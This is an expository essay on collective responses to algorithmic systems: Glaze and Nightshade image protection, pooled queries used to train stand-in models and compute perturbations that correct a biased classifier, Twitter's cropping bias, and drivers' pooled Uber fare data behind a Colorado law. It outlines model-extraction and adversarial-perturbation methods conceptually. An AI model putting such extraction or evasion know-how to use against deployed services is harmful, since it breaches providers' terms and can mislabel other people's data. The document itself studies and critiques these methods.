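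Shan and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter would serve artists, since a developer that discards the altered pictures has stopped training on them. This is a good reply if the artist only wants to be excluded. *Data Leverage* (2020) makes the related point that altered data becomes a data strike when the company can detect and delete it. But a strike by a small group barely affects a model, as the freelancers' case showed. The reply fails if the developer can restore the pictures instead of discarding them, as Foerster and colleagues did.

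### The position in 2026

The tools have changed little since 2024. In July 2026 the Glaze website still offered version 2.1 and listed two known attacks, from 2023 and 2024, but not LightShed. In May 2026 the newest Nightshade release on its download page was 1.0.2, from April 2024. An artist who protects a picture now is therefore using tools that other researchers have already studied and, in Nightshade's case, learned to detect almost perfectly. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeats the objection about timing, which is that the person protecting an image has only one chance.

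Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. By June 2025 the two had passed 8.8 million together, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). The number of users could be higher or lower, because one artist may download several versions, while others use Glaze through a website without downloading it. Download counts also don't show how many altered pictures are online.

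The evidence on commercial systems is narrow. Fawkes worked on three face-recognition services in 2020, and Glaze worked on scenario.gg in 2023, but in both cases the researchers supplied the training pictures. The published Nightshade tests used generators that the researchers had trained or updated. These tests show that altered pictures can spoil a model, but they do not show that pictures posted by artists have spoiled a commercial one. Establishing that would require knowing which pictures the company had collected and what it had filtered out.

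The tools also cannot prevent some imitation. According to the Glaze website, Glaze has little or no effect on styles that a generator has already learned. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image feature to ChatGPT that let users produce pictures within moments in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Copyright may not help either, since legal experts pointed out at the time that it protects particular works and not a style.

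### False security

A weak tool can harm the person it is meant to protect. Someone who had kept her photos or artwork offline may post them because she trusts the tool, and she can't take them back when it fails. Both Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and Hönig and colleagues consider this a reason to warn people against depending on perturbations.

Staying offline also has drawbacks. Over 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey posted their work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it, or expected to, because of AI imitation. More than half of that group thought this would significantly hurt their careers.

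An invented example shows why both sides can be right. Two artists, Ana and Maria, are deciding whether to post new work. Posting would bring Ana €1,000 in commissions and Maria €2,000, but a successful imitation would cost either of them €3,000. The chance of imitation is 50% without the tool. They believe the tool cuts it to 5%, but the actual figure is 40%.

| Average result | Ana | Maria |
|---|---|---|
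| Does not post | €0 | €0 |
| Posts without the tool | −€500 | +€500 |
| Posts with the tool, as she expects | +€850 | +€1,850 |
| Posts with the tool, in reality | −€200 | +€800 |

Maria would have posted anyway, so even a weak tool leaves her €300 better off. The Glaze team has artists like her in mind. Ana would have stayed offline without the tool, but she trusts it and posts, which costs her €200. She would not have posted if she had known the true figure.

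The Glaze team warns users that the tool is not a permanent solution. But Ana can't learn her own risk from a general warning, and Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied widely between artists and that the tools gave them no way to check it. It is safer for an artist to assume the tool does nothing when she decides whether to post, and then to use it if she can accept the visible changes.

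## Pooled queries to correct an image classifier's errors

People can also alter images to change the answers of a classifier that is already in use. In *Test-Time Collective Action*, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) tested whether a group could do this to correct a classifier that makes more mistakes on some kinds of picture than on others.

The example is a photo-sharing site that automatically tags every upload and uses the tags in search and recommendations. The tags work well for most people, but some users' photos are mistagged more often and reach fewer viewers, which is a quality-of-service harm. The affected users want the search to work as well for them as for everyone else, not to break it.

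### From pooled queries to a perturbation

In a hypothetical example, wildlife photographers find that such a site often tags their otters as seals. They begin by pooling queries. For each query, a member submits a picture and records the classifier's answer. In the experiment, this answer was a probability for every class, such as 50% seal, 35% otter and 15% for everything else. If the site limits each account to 100 queries, five members can collect 500 answers. They can use any public pictures of the right general kind, even unlabeled ones.

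The members then train a stand-in model to give the same answers as the site's classifier, mistakes included. They need one because the provider doesn't reveal how each pixel affects its classifier's answer, but they can calculate this for their own model. Bhange and colleagues trained five stand-ins and averaged their answers because a single one can be unreliable.

Next, the collective computes one perturbation, δ, for each badly served class. For otters, it looks for the δ that

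- makes the average of L(x + δ, "otter") as small as possible,
- while no pixel changes by more than ε.

Here x is a picture, and L is the same kind of loss as in the loan simulation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the stand-ins give to "otter", so it falls as that probability rises. The average covers the pictures already classed as otters in the collective's records, since the public pictures have no labels. Under the smaller of the experiment's two limits, a pixel with a brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

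Finally, each photographer adds the otter perturbation to her otter pictures before uploading them. This takes no further queries and works even for photographers who contributed none.

### What the pool achieved

Bhange and colleagues used three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. FairFace contains 108,501 photos of faces labeled by gender, race and age. The researchers gave half of each training set to the simulated provider and half to the collective, so the collective's images closely resembled those used to train the classifier. A real collective's images might match less closely.

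The researchers counted the worst-performing 10% of groups as badly served. The classifier trained on all the provider's data in some runs, while in others the researchers first removed most examples of certain groups to imitate a provider that had neglected them. The perturbations raised accuracy in most setups of both kinds, usually with as few as 500 queries, though results varied more between runs with data removed. A small stand-in worked about as well against two larger classifiers as a stand-in that shared their design, so members don't need to know what kind of model the provider uses.

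For comparison, the researchers simulated people acting alone on the ten worst classes of CIFAR-100. They assigned each of the 1,000 test pictures in these classes to a different simulated person. Each person used SimBA, a method that makes small changes to a picture one after another and keeps those that raise the probability of the right label.

| Query limit per person | Correct labels, acting alone | Correct labels, pooling | Queries in the pool | Members needed to supply them |
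|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 500 | 5 |
| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 1,869 | 3 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 14,293 | 6 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 22,000 | 3 |

With pooled queries, the success rate levelled off near 83%, even when the collective used all its pictures. One perturbation has to suit every picture in a class, whereas someone acting alone can keep adjusting a single picture until the label is right. But the 1,000 people acting alone needed 2.3 million queries in total to reach 97.9%.

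That total looks too high. When the limit rises from 100 to 200 queries, only the 45% of people who still have a wrong label use more, so the average should rise by at most 45 queries, but the published average rises by 88, from 92 to 180. The averages may cover only people whose picture the classifier got wrong at first, in which case the total would be nearer 1.2 million. Pooling would still take only about a fiftieth as many queries.

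The case for pooling is even weaker when people acting alone use a better method. In an appendix, Bhange and colleagues replaced SimBA with Square Attack, which changes square patches at random positions. People acting alone then got 79.4% of labels right with up to 100 queries each, and the collective needed 8,286 pooled queries, or 83 members, to do better. With up to 500 queries each, people acting alone reached 84.4%, slightly more than the pool's 83.3%. The researchers call their main comparison a conservative estimate of the advantage of pooling, but it favors pooling because it uses the weaker solo method.

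Five people with 100 queries and one picture each would therefore do far better working separately than pooling their queries. Pooling makes sense for people with many pictures. A photographer with 20 otter photos might need up to 2,000 queries to correct them one by one, but as a member of the 83-person pool she would contribute 100 queries only once.

### Fairness and the effect on other people

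Bhange and colleagues also checked three common fairness measures, using the smallest pool at which 75% of the badly served group's labels were correct. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group where it is lowest. The equal-opportunity gap compares how often people in each group who deserve a favourable label get it. The disparate impact ratio compares how often each group gets that label, deserved or not. Across FairFace and the two CIFAR sets, most setups improved on all three measures. Worst-group accuracy improved most. Setups that began at 30–40% typically rose above 40%, and several with CIFAR-10 reached 85% or more.

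The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from the design, because each member adds a perturbation that pushes the classifier towards the label she knows is right. That push seems strong, since adding a CIFAR-10 perturbation even to a blank white image raised the probability the classifier gave the target class. The perturbation acts more like a hidden tag naming the class than a clearer picture of the object. This may be why the CIFAR-100 stand-ins were useful even though they never matched the classifier on more than about 42% of pictures.

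A perturbation can also act as a hidden tag for the wrong label. On the CIFAR sets, the perturbations forced a wrong label much less often than they produced the right one. On FairFace, where the classifier chose between two genders, they produced the right label almost 100% of the time, but they also produced the wrong label 65–85% of the time when the researchers added them to faces of the other gender. The high FairFace accuracy therefore shows mainly that the perturbation can override the face. The FairFace tests also allowed nearly four times as much change to each pixel as the CIFAR tests did, and people might well notice changes that large.

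Accuracy for the other CIFAR-100 classes stayed about the same, as expected, because the classifier doesn't change and nobody else alters a picture. Other people can still lose if the labels determine who gets something scarce. For example, the first page of search results has limited space, so when the otter photos move up, someone else's photos move down.

### What members need to know and the provider has to supply

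The method is useful only when people know the correct label and the provider will not accept it from them. A photographer knows that she has photographed an otter, but she does not need a perturbation if the site lets her type in her own tags. A patient who submits a scan to a diagnostic system cannot use the method because she does not know whether she has the disease.

The collective also has to find out which classes the classifier handles badly. The researchers used labelled test images for this, but a real group would have to label some itself.

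Commercial image services supply some of the information the method needs. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.76 million answers from services run by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each with a confidence score. But that score covers only the chosen label, while the simulated collective received the full list of probabilities. A photo-sharing site may show users only the tags and require them to upload a picture to an account for every query.

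Where a service sells queries, money is unlikely to be the obstacle, and limits on each account matter more. Google charged $15 per 10,000 queries for image labelling in 2022, and at that price the largest CIFAR-100 pool would cost $33.

The perturbation also stops being reliable when the provider changes its model. Chen and colleagues tested 63 combinations of service and data set between 2020 and 2022, and performance changed in more than 60% of them. In one test, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose by 4 percentage points in a year, but more than a fifth of its answers changed. Services that recognise facial expressions hardly changed. A perturbation might therefore work for years or fail within a day, and users often don't know that the provider has updated the model. When it failed, the members would have to start again with new answers.

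An earlier method needs labelled photos for training, but afterwards it needs only the new photo, without its label. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a program to alter photos so that a classifier could no longer detect a person's gender from them, without changing the classifier's answer to the actual question.

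Wang and colleagues also tried their program on commercial face services from Alibaba and Baidu, which judged whether people were smiling. They had prepared the program on their own models, without copying either service. On a scale where zero means equal error rates for men and women, the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.037 at Alibaba and from 0.104 to 0.039 at Baidu. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points at Alibaba and by 2.9 at Baidu. Wang and colleagues caution that they designed the method for people with access to the model, and that it is still impractical for services like these. Even so, their test is better evidence about working systems than the pooled-query experiment, in which the researchers trained every classifier themselves.

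### Terms of service and technical defences

Security researchers use the terms "model extraction" and "model stealing" for training a stand-in. A 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids users to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" any component of the service. A collective that trained a stand-in on Gemini's answers would probably break that rule. Amazon's terms are less clear. Its cloud-computing business, AWS, offers an AI image service called Rekognition. Amazon's customer agreement bans reverse engineering and attempts to derive its software's source code, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. But a stand-in imitates answers and contains none of Amazon's code, so a court might not regard training one as reverse engineering.

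Providers have a reason to enforce such rules. As *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) explains, current law protects models as trade secrets, and the owner loses that protection if the model leaks. The US case that gave researchers more freedom to break a website's terms concerned testing for harm, but a collective that copies a model to change its answers is doing more than testing.

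Bhange and colleagues expect providers to have little reason to resist, since providers would presumably prefer correct labels, but a provider may still close the accounts involved. It would first notice several accounts sending hundreds of queries each, which is also what a competitor copying the model would do. For a photographer who sells her work through the site, losing her account would matter much more than getting a few good tags.

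A provider can also make its classifier less sensitive to small changes. The researchers tested randomised smoothing, which does this by adding random noise to the pictures. This weakened the perturbations without making them useless, but it also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures from the badly served groups. On FairFace, members of these groups who used the perturbation were still better off than with the undefended classifier and no perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they were about as well off as before. People who had never heard of the collective, and so didn't use the perturbation, would get worse labels.

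### Classifying gender from faces

More accurate labels don't help people who object to the classification itself. The FairFace tests count an answer as correct if it matches one of the data set's two gender labels. Bhange and colleagues cite Os Keyes, who argues that software that treats gender as binary and visible in a face erases trans people however accurate it is. They also cite research by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and others, who found that commercial services did worse on transgender people and had no category for non-binary people. The collective couldn't find a perturbation to correct a non-binary member's label, because neither of the two labels would be correct.

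The researchers accept that closing the accuracy gap does nothing about this harm, and write that people may need to refuse such systems, opt out of them or contest them instead. One precedent listed in Common Ground Workshop's *Strategy Cards* is Microsoft's decision, reported by the Guardian in 2022, to retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotion. Another is Tickle v Giggle, an Australian case in which a court found that a women-only app that used AI to control entry had discriminated against a trans woman. A perturbation might have got her past such a check, but judging by the FairFace figures, it would have done the same for most men who used it.

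All three researchers and Scheuerman helped organise the workshop behind the cards, held in Montreal in June 2026. Researchers and LGBTQ+ communities met there to discuss what people affected by algorithmic harm need. The cards report no documented case of these communities copying a model or altering inputs in this way, and suggest that either would take a small, skilled group. Before the workshop, the organisers wrote that it remained unclear how to make collective methods both usable and beneficial for the people they are meant to help. The experiment can't answer that, because no affected community took part. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper or repeated the experiment on a working service.

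Kulynych, one of the researchers who proposed protective optimization technologies (POTs), has since become more doubtful about such methods. In his talk *Who Owns Robustness?* in December 2025, five months before the experiment appeared, he argued that the arms race structurally favours the system's owner. He proposed using the same technical tools to audit systems instead of evading them, for example to detect when a credit-scoring system would refuse an applicant whatever she changed. The photographers could do a similar audit by submitting 500 pictures they had labelled themselves and publishing how often the site mistakes an otter for a seal. This would take far less work, because they would not have to train a stand-in model or alter any photos.

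## Evidence gathered by those affected: image cropping and ride-hailing fares

Auditing a system, as Kulynych proposed, changes what the system does only if someone with power over it acts on the result. Two groups gathered evidence that was followed by such action, without needing the provider's help to gather it. In 2020 Twitter users collected evidence of racial bias in the site's picture previews, and the company changed the previews. Starting in 2023, drivers in Colorado pooled records of their Uber fares, and the state legislature made ride-hailing companies disclose how they divide each fare.

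### Testing Twitter's previews

Twitter showed large pictures in its feed as cropped previews. A model trained on records of where people look first scored each part of a picture, and Twitter centred the preview on the highest-scoring part.

Twitter users discovered the problem by accident in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a white academic in Canada, posted screenshots to show that the video-call program Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head. Twitter's preview of the screenshots showed only Madland. The programmer Tony Arcieri then posted tall, narrow images with Barack Obama's face at one end and that of Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at, and swapping the colours of the men's ties made no difference. Other users ran similar tests with cartoon characters and dogs.

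Anyone could run such a test in a minute, and everyone who saw the post could see the result. According to DeVrio and colleagues, users together caused Twitter to reconsider its use of the algorithm by noticing, publicising and testing the problem.

The tests were weak as measurements. People share striking results more than dull ones, and two photographs differ in lighting and contrast as well as the sitter's race. The researcher Vinay Prabhu ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of faces, and the preview showed the Black face 52 times and the white face 40 times. Chance could easily produce that gap, since the margin of error for 92 pairs is about 10 percentage points either way. Detecting a small bias, such as 54% instead of 50%, would take about 600 pairs.

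### What Twitter measured and changed

Twitter first replied that it had tested the model before release and found no racial or gender bias, but that it needed to do more analysis. It published the results in May 2021, and three of its researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, describe the study in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of celebrities in random pairs and recorded which person the model would centre the crop on. Its choices departed from an equal split by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. The racial gap was 7% among women and 2% among men.

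They also checked a complaint that the crops focused on women's bodies. For men and women alike, about three crops in 100 centred on something other than the head, often the number on a sports shirt.

The users had therefore been right about the direction of the racial bias, though their best-known examples suggested a much larger one. A slight average preference in the model can produce such examples because the crop keeps only the highest score. If one face scores 0.61 and the other 0.60, the preview will show the first face every time anyone repeats the test.

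Twitter decided to let people choose how their own pictures appear rather than retrain the model until the gaps closed. It began testing full-size display of ordinary photographs in March 2021 and released it to everyone in May, along with an accurate preview for the person posting. The change also helped groups that nobody had tested.

No law required Twitter to act. The users' evidence gave it a specific fault to investigate, and publicity made the fault embarrassing to ignore, but the company chose both the study and the remedy. It also released the model's code, and in August 2021 it held a contest for outsiders to find further harms. Kulynych won by generating variations of faces and showing that the model often gave higher scores to versions that were younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. With the code, he could test the model far more precisely than users could by posting pictures.

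That openness depended on who ran the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and disbanded its AI ethics team, which DeVrio and colleagues cite as an example of how little lasting power people outside a company may have. The new previews could work without the team, but if users had found another fault, the team would no longer have been there to investigate it.

Even a successful protest can come too late, as with the A-level grades of August 2020. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. Students could show the harm without an audit by comparing the two grades. The government gave way within four days, but universities had already begun filling their places using the algorithm's grades. Some students who regained the grades they needed for their first choice had to wait a year for a place. The teachers' grades were also much higher than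 those of earlier years, which increased competition for popular courses.

### How drivers pooled their fares

A ride-hailing fare is harder to investigate than a cropped picture. The passenger sees the price and the driver sees the pay, but only the company has both for every ride. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a web tool they built with a Colorado drivers' union to estimate the company's take rate, the share of the price it keeps.

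The union had backed a transparency bill that failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data, while drivers had only anecdotes and screenshots. The organisers were preparing to try again in 2024.

Drivers first suspected that Uber deliberately made its bonuses hard to earn. To test this, they would have had to take screenshots of offers that disappeared after 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser suggested studying Uber's take rate (the share of each fare it keeps) instead, because passengers kept telling drivers how much they had paid. The researchers then proposed putting a flyer in each car, with a code that passengers could scan to report the price. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained.

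The researchers used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves gig workers' pay records with the workers' permission. Its Uber records included the passenger's price. Two team members, one of them an Uber driver, took several rides together and confirmed that the records matched what each saw in the app.

### What the records showed

The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, its WhatsApp group and visits to the local airport. Their accounts contained 76,625 usable rides going back to 2017. These are the averages per ride:

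| Rides | Passenger's charge | Uber's fee | Driver's base pay | Tip | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $24.71 | $7.44 | $13.60 | $2.82 | 30% |
| At surge prices | $30.64 | $10.38 | $13.80 | $3.36 | 31% |
| To or from the airport | $58.74 | $17.31 | $30.12 | $7.54 | 29% |

Calacci and colleagues calculate the take rate as

take rate = Uber's fee / (passenger's charge − tip) × 100

The formula gives 34%, not 30%, when applied to the averages in the top row. Both figures may be correct, because averaging the percentage for each ride can give a different answer from dividing the average amounts. A lobbyist could still exploit the difference.

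On surge rides, passengers paid $5.93 more than on the average ride, while drivers' base pay rose by only 20 cents. Uber's fee accounted for $2.94 of the increase and tips for another 54 cents. The table does not show where the remaining $2.25 went. The researchers excluded bonuses, so part of this money may have reached the drivers as surge pay.

The airport result depends on the choice of statistic. Calacci and colleagues report that Uber took a larger share of airport fares, based on the most common take rate, which was 28.5% for those rides and 27.2% for others. But the average take rate for airport rides was slightly below the average for all rides.

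The records also showed that many drivers overestimated Uber's share of their fares. Before seeing their own results, drivers estimated that Uber took 55% and said that 21% would be fair. Uber's actual share for those who answered was 33%. Take rates had peaked at about 44% around 2021–2022 and fallen to about 24% in early 2024, close to what the drivers called fair, before rising again. The union was seeking a law against hidden fees while its own evidence showed the fees falling.

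The 45 drivers were not a random sample. People who join a union's project may be unhappier with their pay than other drivers, and recruiting at an airport tends to attract drivers who work there. The drivers contributed about 1,700 rides each, but more rides per driver would not have made the sample more typical. The tool also left out Lyft, because Argyle's Lyft records did not include the passenger's price.

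Calacci and colleagues removed rides with a negative take rate, which raises the average take rate. Uber had lost money on these rides, for example because the passenger had a discount. If Uber takes 35% on nine rides and loses 15% on a tenth, the average is 30% with the tenth ride and 35% without it. The researchers do not report how many rides they removed for this reason, so the size of the effect is unclear.

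A take rate is also a poor measure of hourly earnings, since a driver can keep most of each fare and still spend half the day waiting. Calacci and colleagues cite an earlier study by the group Rideshare Drivers United that measured earnings more directly. It used about 12,000 rides by 55 drivers in California and found that they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses.

### Consent, privacy and access to the data

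To take part, a driver reads a consent form and links an Uber account to FairFare. The tool then collects records of past rides and checks daily for new ones. Argyle also supplies pay documents, ratings and vehicle details, far more than is needed to calculate the take rate. Drivers can have their data deleted at any time, but passengers have no such choice, even though each record describes a journey one of them took.

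FairFare stores names and account numbers separately from rides, but Uber could still identify a driver from the rides alone. If only one driver picked up one passenger at the airport at 5.12 and another downtown at 6.03, the company could match those trips to its own records. For this reason, only the research team can access the full data. Argyle's terms allow it to pass records only to recipients the worker has approved, and no contract requires it to tell Uber who takes part. Calacci and colleagues still see a risk that Argyle could resell access, or that a platform could get participants' names through a court order.

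The tool works only while Uber lets Argyle read the passenger's price from drivers' accounts. If Uber removed that figure, the researchers would keep their old records but could not calculate take rates for new rides. DoorDash's action against Para shows that platforms do block such access.

In Europe, drivers have a legal right to copies of their personal data, which should let them pool it with less reliance on the platform's cooperation. Worker Info Exchange, a London organisation, tried to use this right on behalf of many workers at once. According to Calacci and colleagues, platforms failed to comply with its requests, and workers had little legal recourse.

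Even when workers have the data, they may disagree about how to share it. Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues, in *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’*, gave 11 platform workers the list of data fields that Uber supplies to drivers in Europe and asked them to design their own data pool. The workers differed widely on what others should be able to see, and their ideas about who should run the pool often conflicted. Any pool is also hard to start, because it offers its first members little. Stein and colleagues propose simple tools that different groups can adapt, instead of a central institution with one set of rules.

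FairFare eased both problems by working through an existing union and collecting data for a specific campaign. Organisers said some drivers still remained wary, however often they explained the project. After a non-profit news organisation publicised FairFare, drivers across the country signed up. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers had contributed data on over 800,000 rides.

### From the data to Senate Bill 24-075

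Colorado's governor signed the transparency bill on 5 June 2024. Calacci and colleagues conclude that FairFare's data "directly influenced" the bill's language, but they acknowledge in their discussion that they can't trace any particular phrase to the data.

The researchers' evidence that their work had influence is a 45-minute interview with two union officials. The officials said that the research gave them a clearer idea of what to argue and what would persuade legislators. They also valued examples of rides on which Uber had taken 80% or more of the fare, which supported drivers' stories better than an average of 30% did. But the officials offered little criticism, and they hoped to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was also a part-time organiser for the union. They did not describe using the data anywhere else in the campaign.

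The bill failed without FairFare in 2023 and passed with it in 2024, but the organisers also had another year to prepare. The data probably made them better negotiators, but they still didn't have enough power to win a limit on take rates or a minimum rate of pay. The term "take rate" does not appear in the law.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) requires the following:

- Before a driver accepts a ride, the company must show the pay, the estimated time and mileage, and the distance and direction of the destination.
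- After the ride, it must show the driver what the passenger paid, what the driver received and any tip, together on one screen. Passengers must see the price and the driver's pay before the company invites them to tip.
- It may not punish drivers for lawfully declining rides by limiting their access to support, ride offers or area preferences. This gives some protection to a driver who turns down low-paid rides.
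- When it blocks a driver's account for 72 hours or more, it must generally explain why within 24 hours and allow the driver to challenge the decision.

Drivers can now calculate the take rate on each ride themselves, without Argyle, but these figures don't show what they have earned after costs. OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* gives the example of a passenger who pays $70 for a 35-mile trip and learns that the driver receives $25. At the US tax authority's 2025 allowance of 70 cents a mile, running the car for those 35 miles costs $24.50. The driver is left with 50 cents, before counting the nine minutes it took to reach the passenger.

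### Whether the platforms comply

Uber sued three weeks before the fare disclosures were due to begin on 1 February 2025, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. On 31 January a federal judge refused to block them, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). The judge said Uber had weakened its case by waiting so long, according to Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al* (2025). His decision did not settle whether the disclosure law was constitutional.

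Both large companies then changed their apps. Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks* reported that Lyft's changes barely inconvenienced passengers. On a test ride with Uber, the reporter waited five minutes for the fare screen and gave up, though the tip option was available in the trip history. A driver told Westword that his screens loaded quickly. One ride is too little to judge Uber's compliance, but it shows that a company can provide the required information so slowly that few passengers will wait to read it.

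Uber also stopped passengers from tipping during a ride and withdrew four benefits from Colorado drivers, including priority support and the option to work in a preferred area. It said it had to make these changes to comply with the law. Elliott Awatt, a driver and member of Colorado Independent Drivers United, which had campaigned for the law, called the changes retaliation and said the law did not require them.

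Each side was partly right about the benefits. Drivers had needed a high acceptance rate to choose their area, and the law no longer lets a company restrict that choice because a driver declines rides, but Uber could have offered it to everyone. Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025) describes another solution, in which an imaginary company offers priority support to drivers who complete 100 rides in three months. The guidance, updated in November 2025, also contradicts Uber on tips, since a company may allow tipping during a ride if it first shows the passenger the expected price and driver's pay.

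Awatt told Westword that Uber takes "50 percent or more of every trip". FairFare's average was 30%, and Uber argued in its lawsuit that part of what it keeps goes to taxes and insurance. FairFare's better data had evidently not replaced the higher figure, which drivers found more persuasive.

Enforcement may depend on drivers and passengers. A company that breaks the law can owe $1,000 to each person affected, so failing to show the required figures to 10,000 passengers could cost it $10 million. But the legislature budgeted for only one and a half extra staff, and the agency's *Transportation Network Company Complaint Form* (2025) states that the agency need not investigate every complaint. People can also sue, and a company that loses must pay their legal costs.

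The provision most useful for future research, in force since 1 August 2026, requires companies to give the state, twice a year, details of one in every 1,000 rides, including what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The state designs the sampling method and can check that companies follow it. A million rides would produce only 1,000 records, but these should represent Colorado's rides far better than 76,625 records from 45 volunteers. The state removes anything that identifies drivers and gives the company a chance to object before the records become public. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published analysis of the first reports.

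A separate law, intended mainly to protect passengers, also took effect in August 2026. Companies must investigate complaints about drivers, including allegations of sexual assault, within seven business days, according to Kramar (2026), in *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month*. A person must also review the case before a company permanently removes a driver, according to Denver7's *New rideshare requirements in Colorado are now in effect*. This gives drivers some protection from automated dismissal.

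### Turkopticon and who gets the credit

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers could rate workers and refuse to pay for finished tasks, but workers could not rate employers. Lilly Irani, later an organiser of the San Diego campaign, and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers review employers. Workers used it to warn each other about employers who paid badly or rejected good work, but it gave them no say over Amazon's rules.

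Irani and Silberman criticised their own success in *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016). Journalists and academics often presented them as inventive designers who had come to the aid of helpless workers, although the tool depended on the workers' unpaid reviews. Such praise can encourage funders to pay for another tool when workers may need lawyers or organisers more.

FairFare carries some of the same risk. The drivers supplied the data and talked the researchers out of a method that could have led to them losing their accounts, and the union did the negotiating. Saying that the tool itself changed the law gives the drivers and the union too little credit. The union also depends on the researchers for analysis, because it receives slides and summaries but cannot search the full data. This restriction protects the drivers' privacy, but if the researchers moved on, the union would have to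 start again with screenshots or wait for the state's reports.
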